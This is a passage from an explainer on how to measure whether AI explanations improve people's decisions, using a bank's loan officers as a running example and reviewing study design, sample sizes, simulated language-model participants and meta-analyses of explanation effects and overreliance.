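- The human-complementary value is the part of this gain that people's decisions don't already capture. It equals the ideal reasoner's score with the features, minus the best score the reasoner could get from knowing only what people had decided.
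- The behavioural value is what people actually gain. It equals their average score with the explanation minus their average score without it, measured in an experiment.

Suppose that approving everyone would be right for 80% of the bank's past loans, that an ideal reasoner could get 87% right, and that someone who knew only the officers' decisions could get 86% right. The theoretical value is then 7 percentage points, but the human-complementary value is 1 point, so even an excellent explanation could add little.

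The ideal reasoner in these definitions knows how often every outcome occurs with every combination of features, and calculates without effort. Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation has no value to such a reasoner if a fixed procedure computes it from features and a prediction that the reasoner already has. Suppose a strategy for deciding on loans uses the features, the prediction and the explanation. A reasoner who isn't given the explanation can run the procedure to obtain it and then follow the same strategy, so being given the explanation can't raise the best possible score. It can't lower that score either, because the reasoner can ignore the explanation. By the same argument, the prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who has all the features that the model uses.

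Real officers sometimes benefit from scores and explanations, so the benefit has to come from their limits. They overlook a line in the file, don't know how much debt matters, or run out of time to weigh the facts. Designers should therefore identify which limit an explanation is meant to overcome. A list of the main reasons for a score could help an officer who overlooks things, but not one who already reads every file closely and judges it well. Guo and colleagues add that someone who knows nothing about how the features relate to the outcome or how good the model is has no basis for judging an explanation. That person needs direct information, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

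The proof doesn't cover explanations that contain facts the person lacks. If the officer's screen doesn't show the postcode but the explanation mentions it, the officer learns something new. The bank could also provide this information by displaying the postcode.

Guo and colleagues illustrate the theoretical value with a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. Ordering one scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, while not ordering one always scores 0.5. An ideal reasoner therefore orders a biopsy whenever the probability of disease is above one half. Using hospital records and chest X-rays, they estimated that this reasoner would score about 0.12, or roughly 25%, more than one who ignores the patient's details. This leaves room for explanations to help. The similar cases they tested as explanations conveyed more about the disease than LIME or SHAP did, but all three conveyed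 much less than the full records.

The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, so the human decisions captured almost none of the possible gain. But those decisions came from a set of rules that Guo and colleagues applied to radiologists' reports, so the figure may be weak evidence about real doctors. The scoring is also questionable, because a missed disease scores the same as a healthy patient spared a biopsy. Scoring missed disease differently could change all three values.

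Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier experiments to study real behaviour. In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, highlighted words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, similar examples by 8 and randomly highlighted words by 7. In an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, who asked people whether beer and book reviews were positive, four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. A possible reason for the difference, based on the framework, is that people are bad at spotting fake reviews and so had much to gain. They can already tell whether a review is positive, and most of the explanations contained almost no information that their decisions didn't already reflect.

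This account is plausible, but Guo and colleagues applied it after the results were known, and to only two experiments. The random highlights also give reason for caution about the 10-point gain. They carried no information about the basis for the model's output, yet the confidence interval for their gain (3 to 10 points) overlaps with that for the real highlights (7 to 13). Much of the benefit may therefore have been unrelated to the content of the explanation, as with the empty explanations in the meal-planning app.

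The framework's most practical use is before an experiment. The bank can record the decisions officers make without explanations, estimate how much the officers are missing, and drop the project if it is close to nothing.

### Measures for the bank

Only the officers receive advice that they can accept or reject, so measures of reliance suit them but not the other people in the loan example. The bank could use these tasks and measures:

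| Person | Task | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Read the letter, then predict the bank's answer to edited applications, such as one with lower debts and a third missed payment | Gain in correct predictions over people whose letter gives no reasons |
| Loan officer | Decide on old loans with known outcomes | H and F, with d′ and c calculated from them, and the cost of the errors |
| Developer | Look for faults that a colleague has planted in a copy of the model | Share of the faults found, and number of false alarms |
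| Regulator | Decide which of several models use the postcode | Share of such models caught, and share of the others wrongly accused |

The 100 old loans in the officers' test have known outcomes, so they can't include anyone the bank turned down. If an explanation makes officers more likely to refuse good customers of a kind the bank has always refused, the test won't reveal it, whatever measure is used.

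## Running a study with people

If the bank wants to know whether explanations help its loan officers, it should first write down a claim that names the people, the comparison and the measure, such as "Officers who see the score and its two main reasons decide correctly on more old loans than officers who see only the score." A vaguer claim, such as "explanations build trust", would let the bank wait for the results and pick whichever looked best.

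### The task

Participants should do the task the claim is about. The meal experiments by Buçinca and colleagues show that a substitute task can be misleading. In these experiments, 183 people did the substitute task of predicting the AI's answers, and 102 judged the meals themselves, using the same 24 pictures. Everyone in the first group and 65 people in the second saw similar meals as explanations for half of the pictures and lists of ingredients for the other half.

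| | Predicting the AI's answer | Judging the meal |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the AI that showed similar meals | 62% | 37% |
| Trusted that AI more | 58% | 35% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong, with similar meals | 40% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong, with ingredient lists | 41% | 48% |

Results from the prediction task did not indicate that similar meals would help people reject wrong advice. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people must study the explanation to predict an AI's answer, but can judge a meal without reading the explanation. They ran both experiments again and got the same main results.

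### The participants

Crowd workers, recruited through websites that pay for small tasks, can reasonably stand in for loan applicants but not for loan officers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that most studies recruit non-experts, although experts and crowd workers can respond differently. It recommends that researchers report objective indicators of participants' knowledge as well as participants' own ratings of it.

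Officers probably make better decisions unaided than crowd workers, which leaves less room for an explanation to help. They have habits that newcomers lack, such as checking payslips first. There are also few officers to study. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) reviewed 97 papers in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* and found expert studies with as few as five radiologists.

Because experts are scarce, researchers often have each one work both with and without explanations. About 30% of the papers that Rong and colleagues reviewed used this within-subjects design, while just over 55% put each person in a single group and the rest combined the two. Expert studies can also be larger. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) aimed for 250 participants. Each clinician decided on four cases, and the researchers withheld the AI's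 advice on one chosen at random.

### Three groups

The bank needs to compare officers who work without the model, officers who see only its score, and officers who see its score with an explanation. Buçinca and colleagues compared all three groups on the real decision. People judged 46% of the meals correctly with no AI, 68% with the AI's answer alone, and 74% with its answer and an explanation.

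Without the group that saw only the AI's answer, the explanations would seem to have added 28 percentage points. In fact, 22 of those points came with the answer alone, so at most 6 belong to the explanations. (Anyone who had always followed the AI would have scored 75%.)

The group without the model shows whether people need it at all. If loan officers were right about 75% of loans on their own, 71% with the score, and 73% with the score and explanations, the explanations would have recovered only half the accuracy lost by showing the score. A fourth group, given explanations that contain no information, would show whether the content matters.

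Published studies often lack one of these groups. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) criticise an earlier experiment with dermatology experts for having no unaided group and no group that saw only the model's answer. Without those groups, nobody could tell whether the model or its explanation had helped.

### The model's accuracy and the participants' pay

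The researcher should show every participant the same number of wrong answers from the model. If the model is right 85% of the time and each officer sees ten randomly chosen loans, about one officer in five will see no errors at all. If every officer sees two errors, for example, they all have the same number of chances to rely on the model when it is wrong. If that makes errors more common than in daily work, the researcher should say so.

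Officers also need to know what counts as a good decision. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) gives the example of people who decide whether to take an umbrella after seeing a weather forecast. Taking one may be a good decision even if it stays dry. Both the participant making the choice and the researcher judging it need to know the chance of rain and how bad each mistake would be. Of 39 studies that claimed to have found flaws in people's decisions with AI, only 10 gave participants enough information to work out the best decision.

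The bank should therefore tell officers how often applicants repay, how often the model is right and how the bank will score each kind of mistake. It should also base their pay on that scoring. If the bank counts a default as five times as bad as a lost customer but pays a flat amount per correct answer, it gives officers a reason to approve some loans that are too risky under its own scoring.

### How many people

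The number of people depends on the size of the effect, expressed as a standardised mean difference *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by their common standard deviation. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference (80% power) with a two-sided test at the 5% level,

*people per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²*

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Research on explanations and decisions has produced effect sizes as different as 0.52 and 0.09, which lead to very different studies:

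| *d* | People per group | People in three groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 58 | 174 |
| 0.35 | 128 | 384 |
| 0.09 | 1,940 | 5,820 |

The formula can be checked against *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), which used statistical software to calculate the sample size needed to detect a difference of 0.35 and got 130 people per group.

If officers' accuracy has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, a *d* of 0.52 is a gain of about 4 points and a *d* of 0.09 is a gain of 0.7 points. Few banks could recruit 5,820 loan officers for a study. A within-subjects design needs fewer people because it compares each officer's accuracy with and without explanations. If these two measurements have a correlation of 0.5, the study needs 29 officers in total for the larger effect and about 970 for the smaller. But officers may remember what they learned from the explanations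 when they work without them.

Typical studies are too small to reliably detect anything but large effects. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) counted 121 user studies, which averaged 95 participants, and 81 had fewer than 100. (Some were interview studies, which don't need large samples.) If a researcher divides 95 people into three groups of about 32, the study has 80% power only for differences between two groups of 0.70 standard deviations or more. It would detect a true difference of 0.52 about 55% of the time and one of 0.09 about 6% of the time. An observed difference must be at least 0.49 to be significant in such a study, so any significant result would exaggerate a true effect of 0.09 more than fivefold.

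Many researchers assume a medium-sized effect when choosing a sample size. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study of explanations for credit limits, did this and arrived at 53 people per group. That number is sensible if the assumption is right, but the study would probably miss a small effect.

### Registration and the pilot

Before collecting data, the bank should file a dated copy of its study plan in a public registry. The plan should state the claim being tested, the main measure, the number of participants, the rules for excluding any of them and the statistical test. Readers can then check whether the bank changed the plan after seeing the results.

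A pilot with a few people shows whether the instructions make sense and how long the task takes, but it estimates the size of the effect poorly. With 20 people per group, the margin of error on the effect size *d* is about ±0.6, so the pilot couldn't distinguish an effect of 0.52 from one of 0.09.

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) is an experiment on how people cooperate in groups that include an AI. The researchers had registered a plan to calculate the sample size from the pilot, but the pilot's effects were close to zero, so the calculation gave an unrealistically large number of people. They instead chose the smallest difference they would care about, tested whether the true difference was smaller than that, and reported the change of plan.

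The bank could decide from the start that a gain of less than two points isn't worth the cost of explanations. A confidence interval from −1 to +1 would then rule out a worthwhile gain. An interval from −5 to +7 is also "not significant", but the bank would learn almost nothing from it.

### Repeated answers and exclusions

Twenty-four answers from one person are worth less than one answer from each of 24 people, because a careful person tends to be careful throughout. If each person gives *m* answers, and ρ (the intraclass correlation) measures how alike one person's answers are, then

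*effective number of answers = number of answers / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)*

Judging by their test statistics, Buçinca and colleagues treated 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent when they compared people who saw explanations with people who saw only the AI's answer. If ρ were only 0.05, the answers would be worth about 940 independent ones, and the p-value for the six-point gain would rise from 0.02 to about 0.12, which is not significant. The sepsis study allowed for values of ρ from 0.1 to 0.4. The finding that similar meals helped people catch the AI's errors doesn't have this problem, because that test compared each person's results under the two kinds of explanation.

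The usual remedy is a mixed-effects model, a regression that gives each person and each loan file its own baseline. Without a baseline for each file, a few unusually easy files could produce a difference that wouldn't recur with others.

Researchers commonly exclude people who fail attention checks, such as a question that tells them which answer to select. They should report how many people they excluded from each group, and the results with and without those people. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 41.4% of participants failed at least one of three checks. The researchers couldn't rule out an error in the answer key for one check, so they kept everyone in the main analysis and showed that excluding those who failed barely changed the results.

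### When to interview or observe instead

Designing an experiment requires knowing what question to ask. If the bank doesn't know what officers do with a score, it will learn more by watching them work, as the Norwegian team found with the clinicians who replayed videos of infants. *An Overview of Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (Xai)* (2024) describes such observational studies as often less rigorous than experiments but closest to real use. One of its examples is a study of how data scientists used SHAP and similar tools, which found possible misconceptions.

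Interviews are also better than a tiny experiment. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found 21 purely quantitative studies with 16 participants or fewer, only six of which acknowledged the sample size as a limitation. A bank with eight officers would learn more by discussing ten difficult files with each of them than by comparing two groups of four.

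Observing people can change what they do, though. Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 people to think aloud while judging meals. Eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the prediction task. But most of those who judged meals silently had preferred the ingredient lists. Talking may have made the 11 study the explanations more closely, but they were also mostly graduate students, which may partly explain the difference. The bank could let officers work in silence and ask about their decisions afterwards.

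### Language models in place of participants

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so some researchers have language models answer in their place. Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-ARENA*, had GPT-5.4 rate explanations from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, such as clarity and actionability, while playing a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user. They then had 48 people rate some of the same explanations. Four explanations and eight qualities gave 32 average ratings to compare, and the rank correlation between people and model was 0.69. (A value of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.)

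That figure overstates how useful the model would be to a designer. If people and the model both rated every explanation high for clarity and low for actionability, the correlation would be high even if they disagreed about which explanation was best. For single qualities, the correlation ranged from 1.00 for simplicity to −0.89 for actionability, where the model ranked the explanations in nearly the reverse of people's order. Each of these figures is based on only four explanations, so none is reliable. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues recommend the method for screening explanations but say it doesn't replace people.

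In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) tested behaviour as well as ratings. They adapted five earlier studies with people and ran them on 14 language models. The average rank correlation with the human results was 0.65, and it was 0.67 for the study of reliance on advice. But that study ranked only three conditions, and a random ordering of three has a positive correlation with the human one half the time. In another of the five, where people had used explanations to improve a model, two Claude models ranked the kinds of explanation in nearly the reverse of the human order.

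Kenny and colleagues also work out when a language model is sure to rank two explanations as people do. If μ is people's average result with an explanation and ε is the language model's error in reproducing it, the order is safe when

*|ε₁ − ε₂| < |μ₁ − μ₂|*

Suppose loan officers are right about 71% of loans without explanations and 72% with them. If a language model simulating the officers scores 10 points too high without explanations and 8 points too high with them, it gets 81% and 80%, so explanations appear to reduce accuracy when they actually improve it. Simulated participants are therefore least dependable when the real effect is small, and running thousands more of them doesn't help, because the error comes from the language model.

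Language models may also lack the limits that make explanations useful to people. In a text version of the reliance study, the models did so well unaided that advice had little room to improve their performance.

Other tests give reason for caution about simulated participants. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) found that GPT-4o, now an old model, did not accurately reproduce the behaviour of 30 people. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) notes that simulated answers change with the persona, the wording of the prompt and the order of the options.

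A safer approach combines simulated and real participants. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes trying to make a language model interchangeable with people from statistical calibration, which uses some human data to correct the simulated results. Suppose explanations raise simulated officers' accuracy by 6 points over 1,000 loans. Real officers also judge a random 200 of those loans, and on these the gain is 5 points for the simulated officers and 2 for the real ones. The simulation overstates the gain by 3 points on this sample, so the corrected estimate for all 1,000 loans is 6 − 3 = 3 points. Under explicit assumptions, this estimate can be more precise than one based on the real officers' results alone.

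Simulated participants are also useful before a study begins. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses them to find questions that different groups might interpret differently, so that researchers can reword those questions.

### A checklist for a published study

The same steps can be used to check someone else's study. Bogani and colleagues tested concept bottleneck models, which predict from named concepts that a user can inspect and correct. In one experiment, people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in the other, they told two species of sparrow apart.

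| Question | Answer for this study |
|---|---|
| Did people do the real task? | Yes, they classified the emails and birds themselves. |
| Do the participants match the intended users? | They do for emails. For birds, they were members of the public with no special knowledge. |
| Are the comparison groups complete? | Yes. There were groups with no support, the model's answer only, the answer with concepts, and the answer with concepts they could edit. |
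| Was the model's accuracy fixed? | Yes, it was right on eight of each person's ten items. |
| Did pay depend on correct answers? | Partly. The five most accurate people in each group won £5. |
| Was the sample large enough? | It had at least 85 people per group, enough for a *d* of about 0.43 between two groups. |
| Did the analysis allow for repeated answers? | Yes, with mixed-effects models for people and items. |
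| Were exclusions few and evenly spread? | They were few for emails (9%). For birds they were many (38%) and very uneven. |

Anyone who always followed the model would get eight out of ten, so the prize for finishing in the top five gave participants a reason to risk disagreeing with it.

The exclusions are a bigger problem because they were uneven. Of the 196 people who failed an attention check in the bird experiment, 130 were in the group with no support and only 9 were in the group that could edit concepts. The people left in the unsupported group may therefore have been unusually attentive, which would make the model's help look smaller than it was. To fill the gaps, Bogani and colleagues assigned the last 151 people to particular groups instead of at random. They got the same results from the first 400 people alone, but the exclusions among those 400 were still uneven.

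People identified 73% of the birds correctly with no support, 79% with only the model's answer, 82% with the answer and concepts, and 83% with the answer and concepts they could edit. Both groups with concepts did significantly better than the unsupported group, but not significantly better than the answer-only group. The sample was too small to rule out a gain of a few points from the concepts.

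Bogani and colleagues conclude that editable concepts can improve on the model's answer alone. For overall accuracy, that conclusion depends on leaving out the 30 of 86 people who never edited a concept. The other 56 averaged 86%, compared with 79% for everyone who saw only the answer, and the difference was barely statistically significant. But people who edit concepts may be keener than average, and the comparison group still included less keen people. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that the same exclusion made no difference in the email experiment. The result could justify a bank testing editable concepts with its own officers, but not yet buying them.

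## What explanations do to people's decisions

Loan officers will probably make better decisions if they see a good model's score, but adding an explanation to the score will probably improve those decisions very little. Haag (2026) reached this conclusion in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, a meta-analysis that pools the results of many experiments and gives more weight to the more precise ones.

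Haag used 27 articles containing 33 studies. People in these studies made judgments that had a right answer, such as whether a mushroom was edible or a borrower would repay. Haag left out experiments in which people only guessed the model's output or the same people worked under several conditions.

| Comparison | People | Results pooled | Standardised mean difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
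| Model's answer and explanation, against no help | 4,589 | 38 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Model's answer and explanation, against the answer alone | 7,706 | 68 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

For the bank's officers, these would be gains of about 4 and 0.7 percentage points. If accuracy follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with an explained answer is more accurate than a randomly chosen person with no help about 64% of the time, but more accurate than one with an unexplained answer only about 53% of the time.

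Only the second row isolates the explanation, because people in the first comparison got the model's answer as well.

### How far to trust the small effect

Even 0.09 may be too high, because explanations added more in studies with a higher risk of bias. Haag rated each study's risk, marking it down if, for example, the researchers didn't describe how they had assigned people to groups, or if they dropped eligible people afterwards. Explanations added 0.05 in the seventeen low-risk studies, 0.11 in the twelve that raised some concerns and 0.28 in the four high-risk ones.

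The low-risk figure isn't statistically significant. Its interval runs from −0.04 to 0.14, so an average gain of more than about one percentage point for the bank's officers would be surprising. Without the high-risk studies, the pooled effect is 0.07, and its interval just includes zero. Four studies are too few to prove that poor methods caused the larger effects. In the comparison with no help, the benefit was larger in the low-risk studies than in those with some concerns (0.62 against 0.37), so weak methods don't inflate every result.

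The three types of explanation did not differ significantly in their effect on accuracy. Compared with the model's answer alone, feature attributions raised accuracy by 0.11, similar examples raised it by 0.07 and counterfactuals lowered it by 0.02. Only the effect of feature attributions differed significantly from zero. The intervals for examples and counterfactuals are wide, so one of them could still have a useful advantage.

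The effect of adding an explanation also varied between experiments, and about 50% of that variation was beyond what chance would produce. When Haag removed the five most unusual of the 68 results, that share fell to 15%, while the average effect changed only from 0.09 to 0.10. Most experiments therefore showed a similar, small effect, and a few had quite different results.

Three of the studies were about lending, and their results disagree. According to Haag's summaries, Kevin Bauer and colleagues found that feature attributions changed how people weighed facts about borrowers, and sometimes led them to worse decisions than seeing the model's answer alone did. Navita Goyal and colleagues found that explanations generally improved loan decisions but also brought people closer to the model's biases. Johannes Jakubik and colleagues found no significant difference between kinds of support.

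### Two other meta-analyses

An earlier analysis by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) pooled experiments from nine articles and reached nearly the same averages as Haag's. People did 0.59 better with explained answers than with no help (33 comparisons), and 0.07 better than with unexplained answers (11 comparisons, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.30). This only weakly confirms Haag's result, because at least five of the nine articles are also among Haag's 27.

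Schemmer and colleagues also report a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably fall. For adding an explanation to the model's answer, the interval is −0.59 to 0.74, so explanations can do substantial harm or good in some settings even when the average effect is near zero.

The average gain from explained answers over no help was 0.72 when people judged text, but only 0.01 when they judged tables of facts. This may not be bad news for a bank, because the low average for tables may reflect the task rather than the type of data. Seven of the eight results for tables came from predicting what criminal defendants would do, which is hard for people and models alike. The eighth, on predicting incomes, showed a gain of 0.78.

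The income result and one of the seven results on defendants come from *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020). The explanations were Anchor rules, which name facts that almost guarantee the model's answer. Each group had 50 people.

| Share of decisions correct | No help | Model's answer | Answer and rule |
|---|---|---|---|
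| Does this person earn over $50,000? | 64.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% |
| Will this defendant reoffend? | 63.7% | 63.9% | 60.0% |

People given the same kind of explanation did slightly better on one task and worse on the other. Alufaisan and colleagues concluded that the model's answers tended to help, but that the explanations added no particular benefit.

The third meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), makes a tougher comparison by testing whether a person and a model together do better than whichever of them is better alone. It covers 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. People working with AI did better than people working alone (effect size 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (effect size −0.23, confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Results did not differ significantly between experiments with explanations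 and those without.

The results of the three analyses are compatible because they concern different comparisons. People usually do better with a model's answer than without it, and adding an explanation helps little more. But people who have the answer still often do worse than the model alone, because they reject some of its good advice and accept some of its bad advice.

Haag's analysis is the better guide to the effect of explanations because it compared people within the same experiment. Vaccaro and colleagues compared different experiments, which also differed in their tasks and models. They found signs that researchers were more likely to publish when AI had helped people, so their estimate of 0.64 may be too high.

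In the analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, the result did depend on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. One research team found both patterns using the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each task. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was still below the AI. On pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

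If the bank's model is more accurate than its officers, the bank should therefore expect their overrides to lower accuracy on average. However, Vaccaro and colleagues accept that people may still be worth including if they prevent rare but very damaging errors. These averages also don't measure what an explanation does for applicants who are refused.

### Accepting right and wrong advice alike

Averages can't show why explanations add so little. The most influential answer comes from an experiment in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020). The paper notes that in eight earlier studies where explanations seemed to help, including one on loan defaults, the AI alone would have done better than the people it was helping. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and the two together 75%. In such a study, an explanation could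 raise accuracy merely by persuading people to follow the AI more often.

They therefore chose tasks and examples on which people and the AI were about equally good. Crowd workers judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was positive, or answered 20 questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions. The team recruited 1,626 people, and about 100 completed each version of each task. Those judging reviews got a bonus if they were right on more than 90% of them, which nobody could achieve by always agreeing with the AI.

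Some people worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the rest saw an explanation as well. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that counted most towards the answer, or towards both possible answers. For the law questions, it was a short written argument. An "adaptive" version included support for a second answer only when the AI's confidence was low. The researchers produced some of the explanations themselves to test whether better ones would work.

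On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. They were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, which was better than people or the AI alone, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words. No kind of explanation significantly improved on the confidence score in any of the three tasks. (Haag's appendix describes the explanations as an improvement, but the paper reports none.) People called the human-made explanations useful more often than the automatic ones, 53% against 38% for beer reviews, but did not make better decisions with them.

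The net effect was small because two changes cancelled out. For beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they became more willing to agree with it regardless of the quality of its advice. The adaptive explanations made people agree less when the AI was unsure, but they then had to find the right answer themselves, and their overall accuracy didn't improve.

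Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues point out that people found most of the AI's mistakes on books easy to spot, so they may have learned early on to be careful. 30% of those judging books said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of those answering law questions.

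The AI was wrong on only eight reviews in each set and seven of the law questions, so different examples might have changed these patterns. The participants were also crowd workers with little at stake, though later studies tested professionals.

### Clinicians and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) examined whether explanations would alert clinicians to a model's systematic bias. A regulator might hope explanations would reveal a similar bias if the bank's model marked down a whole postcode.

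Hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause in each case. Two descriptions came without AI input, to establish a baseline, and six came with a model's predictions. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw the predictions with explanations, which were heatmaps of the patients' images, and 231 saw them without.

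With an ordinary model and its heatmaps, diagnostic accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher than with no advice. That gain came from the prediction and the heatmap together, so it doesn't show that heatmaps help. With a systematically biased model, accuracy was 11.3 points lower than with no advice, and the heatmaps did not undo the loss. The loss is the more important result because these were trained people doing a version of their own job.

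The patients were hypothetical, and a clinician treating a real patient could have ordered another test or asked a colleague. The result is still a warning for a bank that expects explanations to reveal a biased model to its officers, who see one file at a time.

### Factory workers and radiologists

Heatmaps can help people make better decisions. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner et al., 2024) tested them with factory workers inspecting products and radiologists examining X-rays. In both groups, people who saw the AI's answer with a heatmap performed better than people who saw the answer alone.

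Senoner's result is compatible with Jabbour's. Jabbour's team tested whether heatmaps would protect clinicians from a model with a built-in bias, whereas Senoner's team tested whether they would help people use a model that was meant to be good. But Senoner's result rules out the simplest interpretation of the earlier work, that explanations only make people more compliant. Neither experiment is among Haag's 27 articles, so the average of 0.09 doesn't include them.

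### Why the results differ

Haag explains this with cognitive fit, a theory Iris Vessey proposed in 1991 to explain why graphs suit some tasks and tables suit others. People solve a problem more easily when information comes in a form that matches what they have to do with it. Otherwise they have to translate it first, which takes effort and causes mistakes. This would explain why no type of explanation works best overall. A counterfactual may suit an applicant planning to reapply but only slow down an officer who has to approve or reject the application.

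Heatmaps for inspection fit their task well because they mark a place on a picture that the worker is already searching. Bansal's highlights also appeared in the text people were reading, so that nobody had to look back and forth, but they didn't help. In an experiment on toxic online comments by Samuel Carton and colleagues, people were right 52.5% of the time with the model's answer alone and between 51.8% and 52.6% with three kinds of highlighting. A convenient format may be necessary, but it is evidently not enough. None of Haag's figures measure fit directly either, so there is a risk of concluding that an explanation fitted the task just because it worked.

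A second account starts from automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's advice over one's own judgement even when better information is at hand. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies of it with 19,774 participants. They distinguish errors of commission, in which someone acts on bad advice without checking it, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. They conclude that explanations often fail to reduce the bias. Technical explanations can overload people, and simple ones can reassure them too much, especially less experienced staff who know little about AI.

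The results for Jabbour's clinicians and Bansal's beer and law tasks fit well with errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice from the AI. The book reviews don't fit, because many people ignored the AI, and neither do other experiments in which people rejected too much good advice. Heatmaps also helped Senoner's experts, so explanations don't merely increase automation bias. Romeo and Conti searched for studies about overreliance, so their review can show how it arises but not how common it is.

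*In Search of Verifiability*, by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, argues that an explanation helps a decision only to the extent that it lets the person check whether the AI's answer is right, so knowing how the AI reasoned isn't enough. They add that most tasks don't allow easy checking, whatever the explanation, which would account for the long run of disappointing results.

Explanations differ in how much they help people check a model's answer. A worker who sees a bright patch on a picture of a product can look there for a scratch. A clinician who sees a bright patch over part of a lung knows that this area affected the model's output, but still has to work out whether the cause is pneumonia or heart failure. When a model judges a beer review, checking its verdict from highlighted words is not much easier than reading the review. Of the participants in Bansal's study who described how they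 had used the AI, 42% mentioned using the explanations, but only 5% said they had used them to check its reasoning. Another 9% said they had used them to read faster, a benefit that accuracy scores don't measure.

Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, should also be worse when the machine's work is harder to check. Romeo and Conti cite earlier research that found this pattern. On this view, people accept advice by default when checking it takes a lot of effort, and an explanation reduces errors by making the advice easier to check.

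This account fits the experiments better than the other two, but Fok and Weld devised it to make sense of results they already knew. Researchers can also easily call a task checkable after learning that explanations helped with it. A fairer test would have independent judges rate, before an experiment, how quickly each explanation lets someone confirm or reject the answer. If the claim is right, the ratings should predict which explanations help.

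Lending would be a hard case, because nobody will know for years whether an applicant will repay. The statement "Debts at 45% of income lowered the score the most" doesn't help a loan officer check that. The statement "The file records two missed payments in March" gives the officer something to ask the applicant about. Calling the applicant can't confirm the prediction, but the officer may learn that the bank made a mistake and the prediction was based on a false record.

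## Changing the interaction when people rely on wrong advice

Overreliance is easiest to spot when some people judge the same cases without the model's help. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran such a comparison with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think*. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI named the right ingredient for 75% of the meals. Some people worked without it, some saw its suggestion and explanation at once, and others had to stop and think first.

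| Share of answers about the ingredient | No AI | Explained suggestion at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Same as the AI's wrong answer | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, people working without it found the right ingredient about half the time, but people who saw its suggestion with an explanation almost never did. The meals weren't too hard, so the advice must have caused most of these errors.

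### Making people think first

The third column combines three designs. People either answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. Such designs are called cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt snap judgements. The hope is that people who already have an answer will read the explanation to find out why the AI disagrees.

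Forced reflection more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, though people still did worse than with no AI. It barely changed accuracy across all meals, so it must have made people less accurate when the AI was right. The rounded averages imply accuracy on those meals of about 72% with ordinary explanations and 67% with forced reflection.

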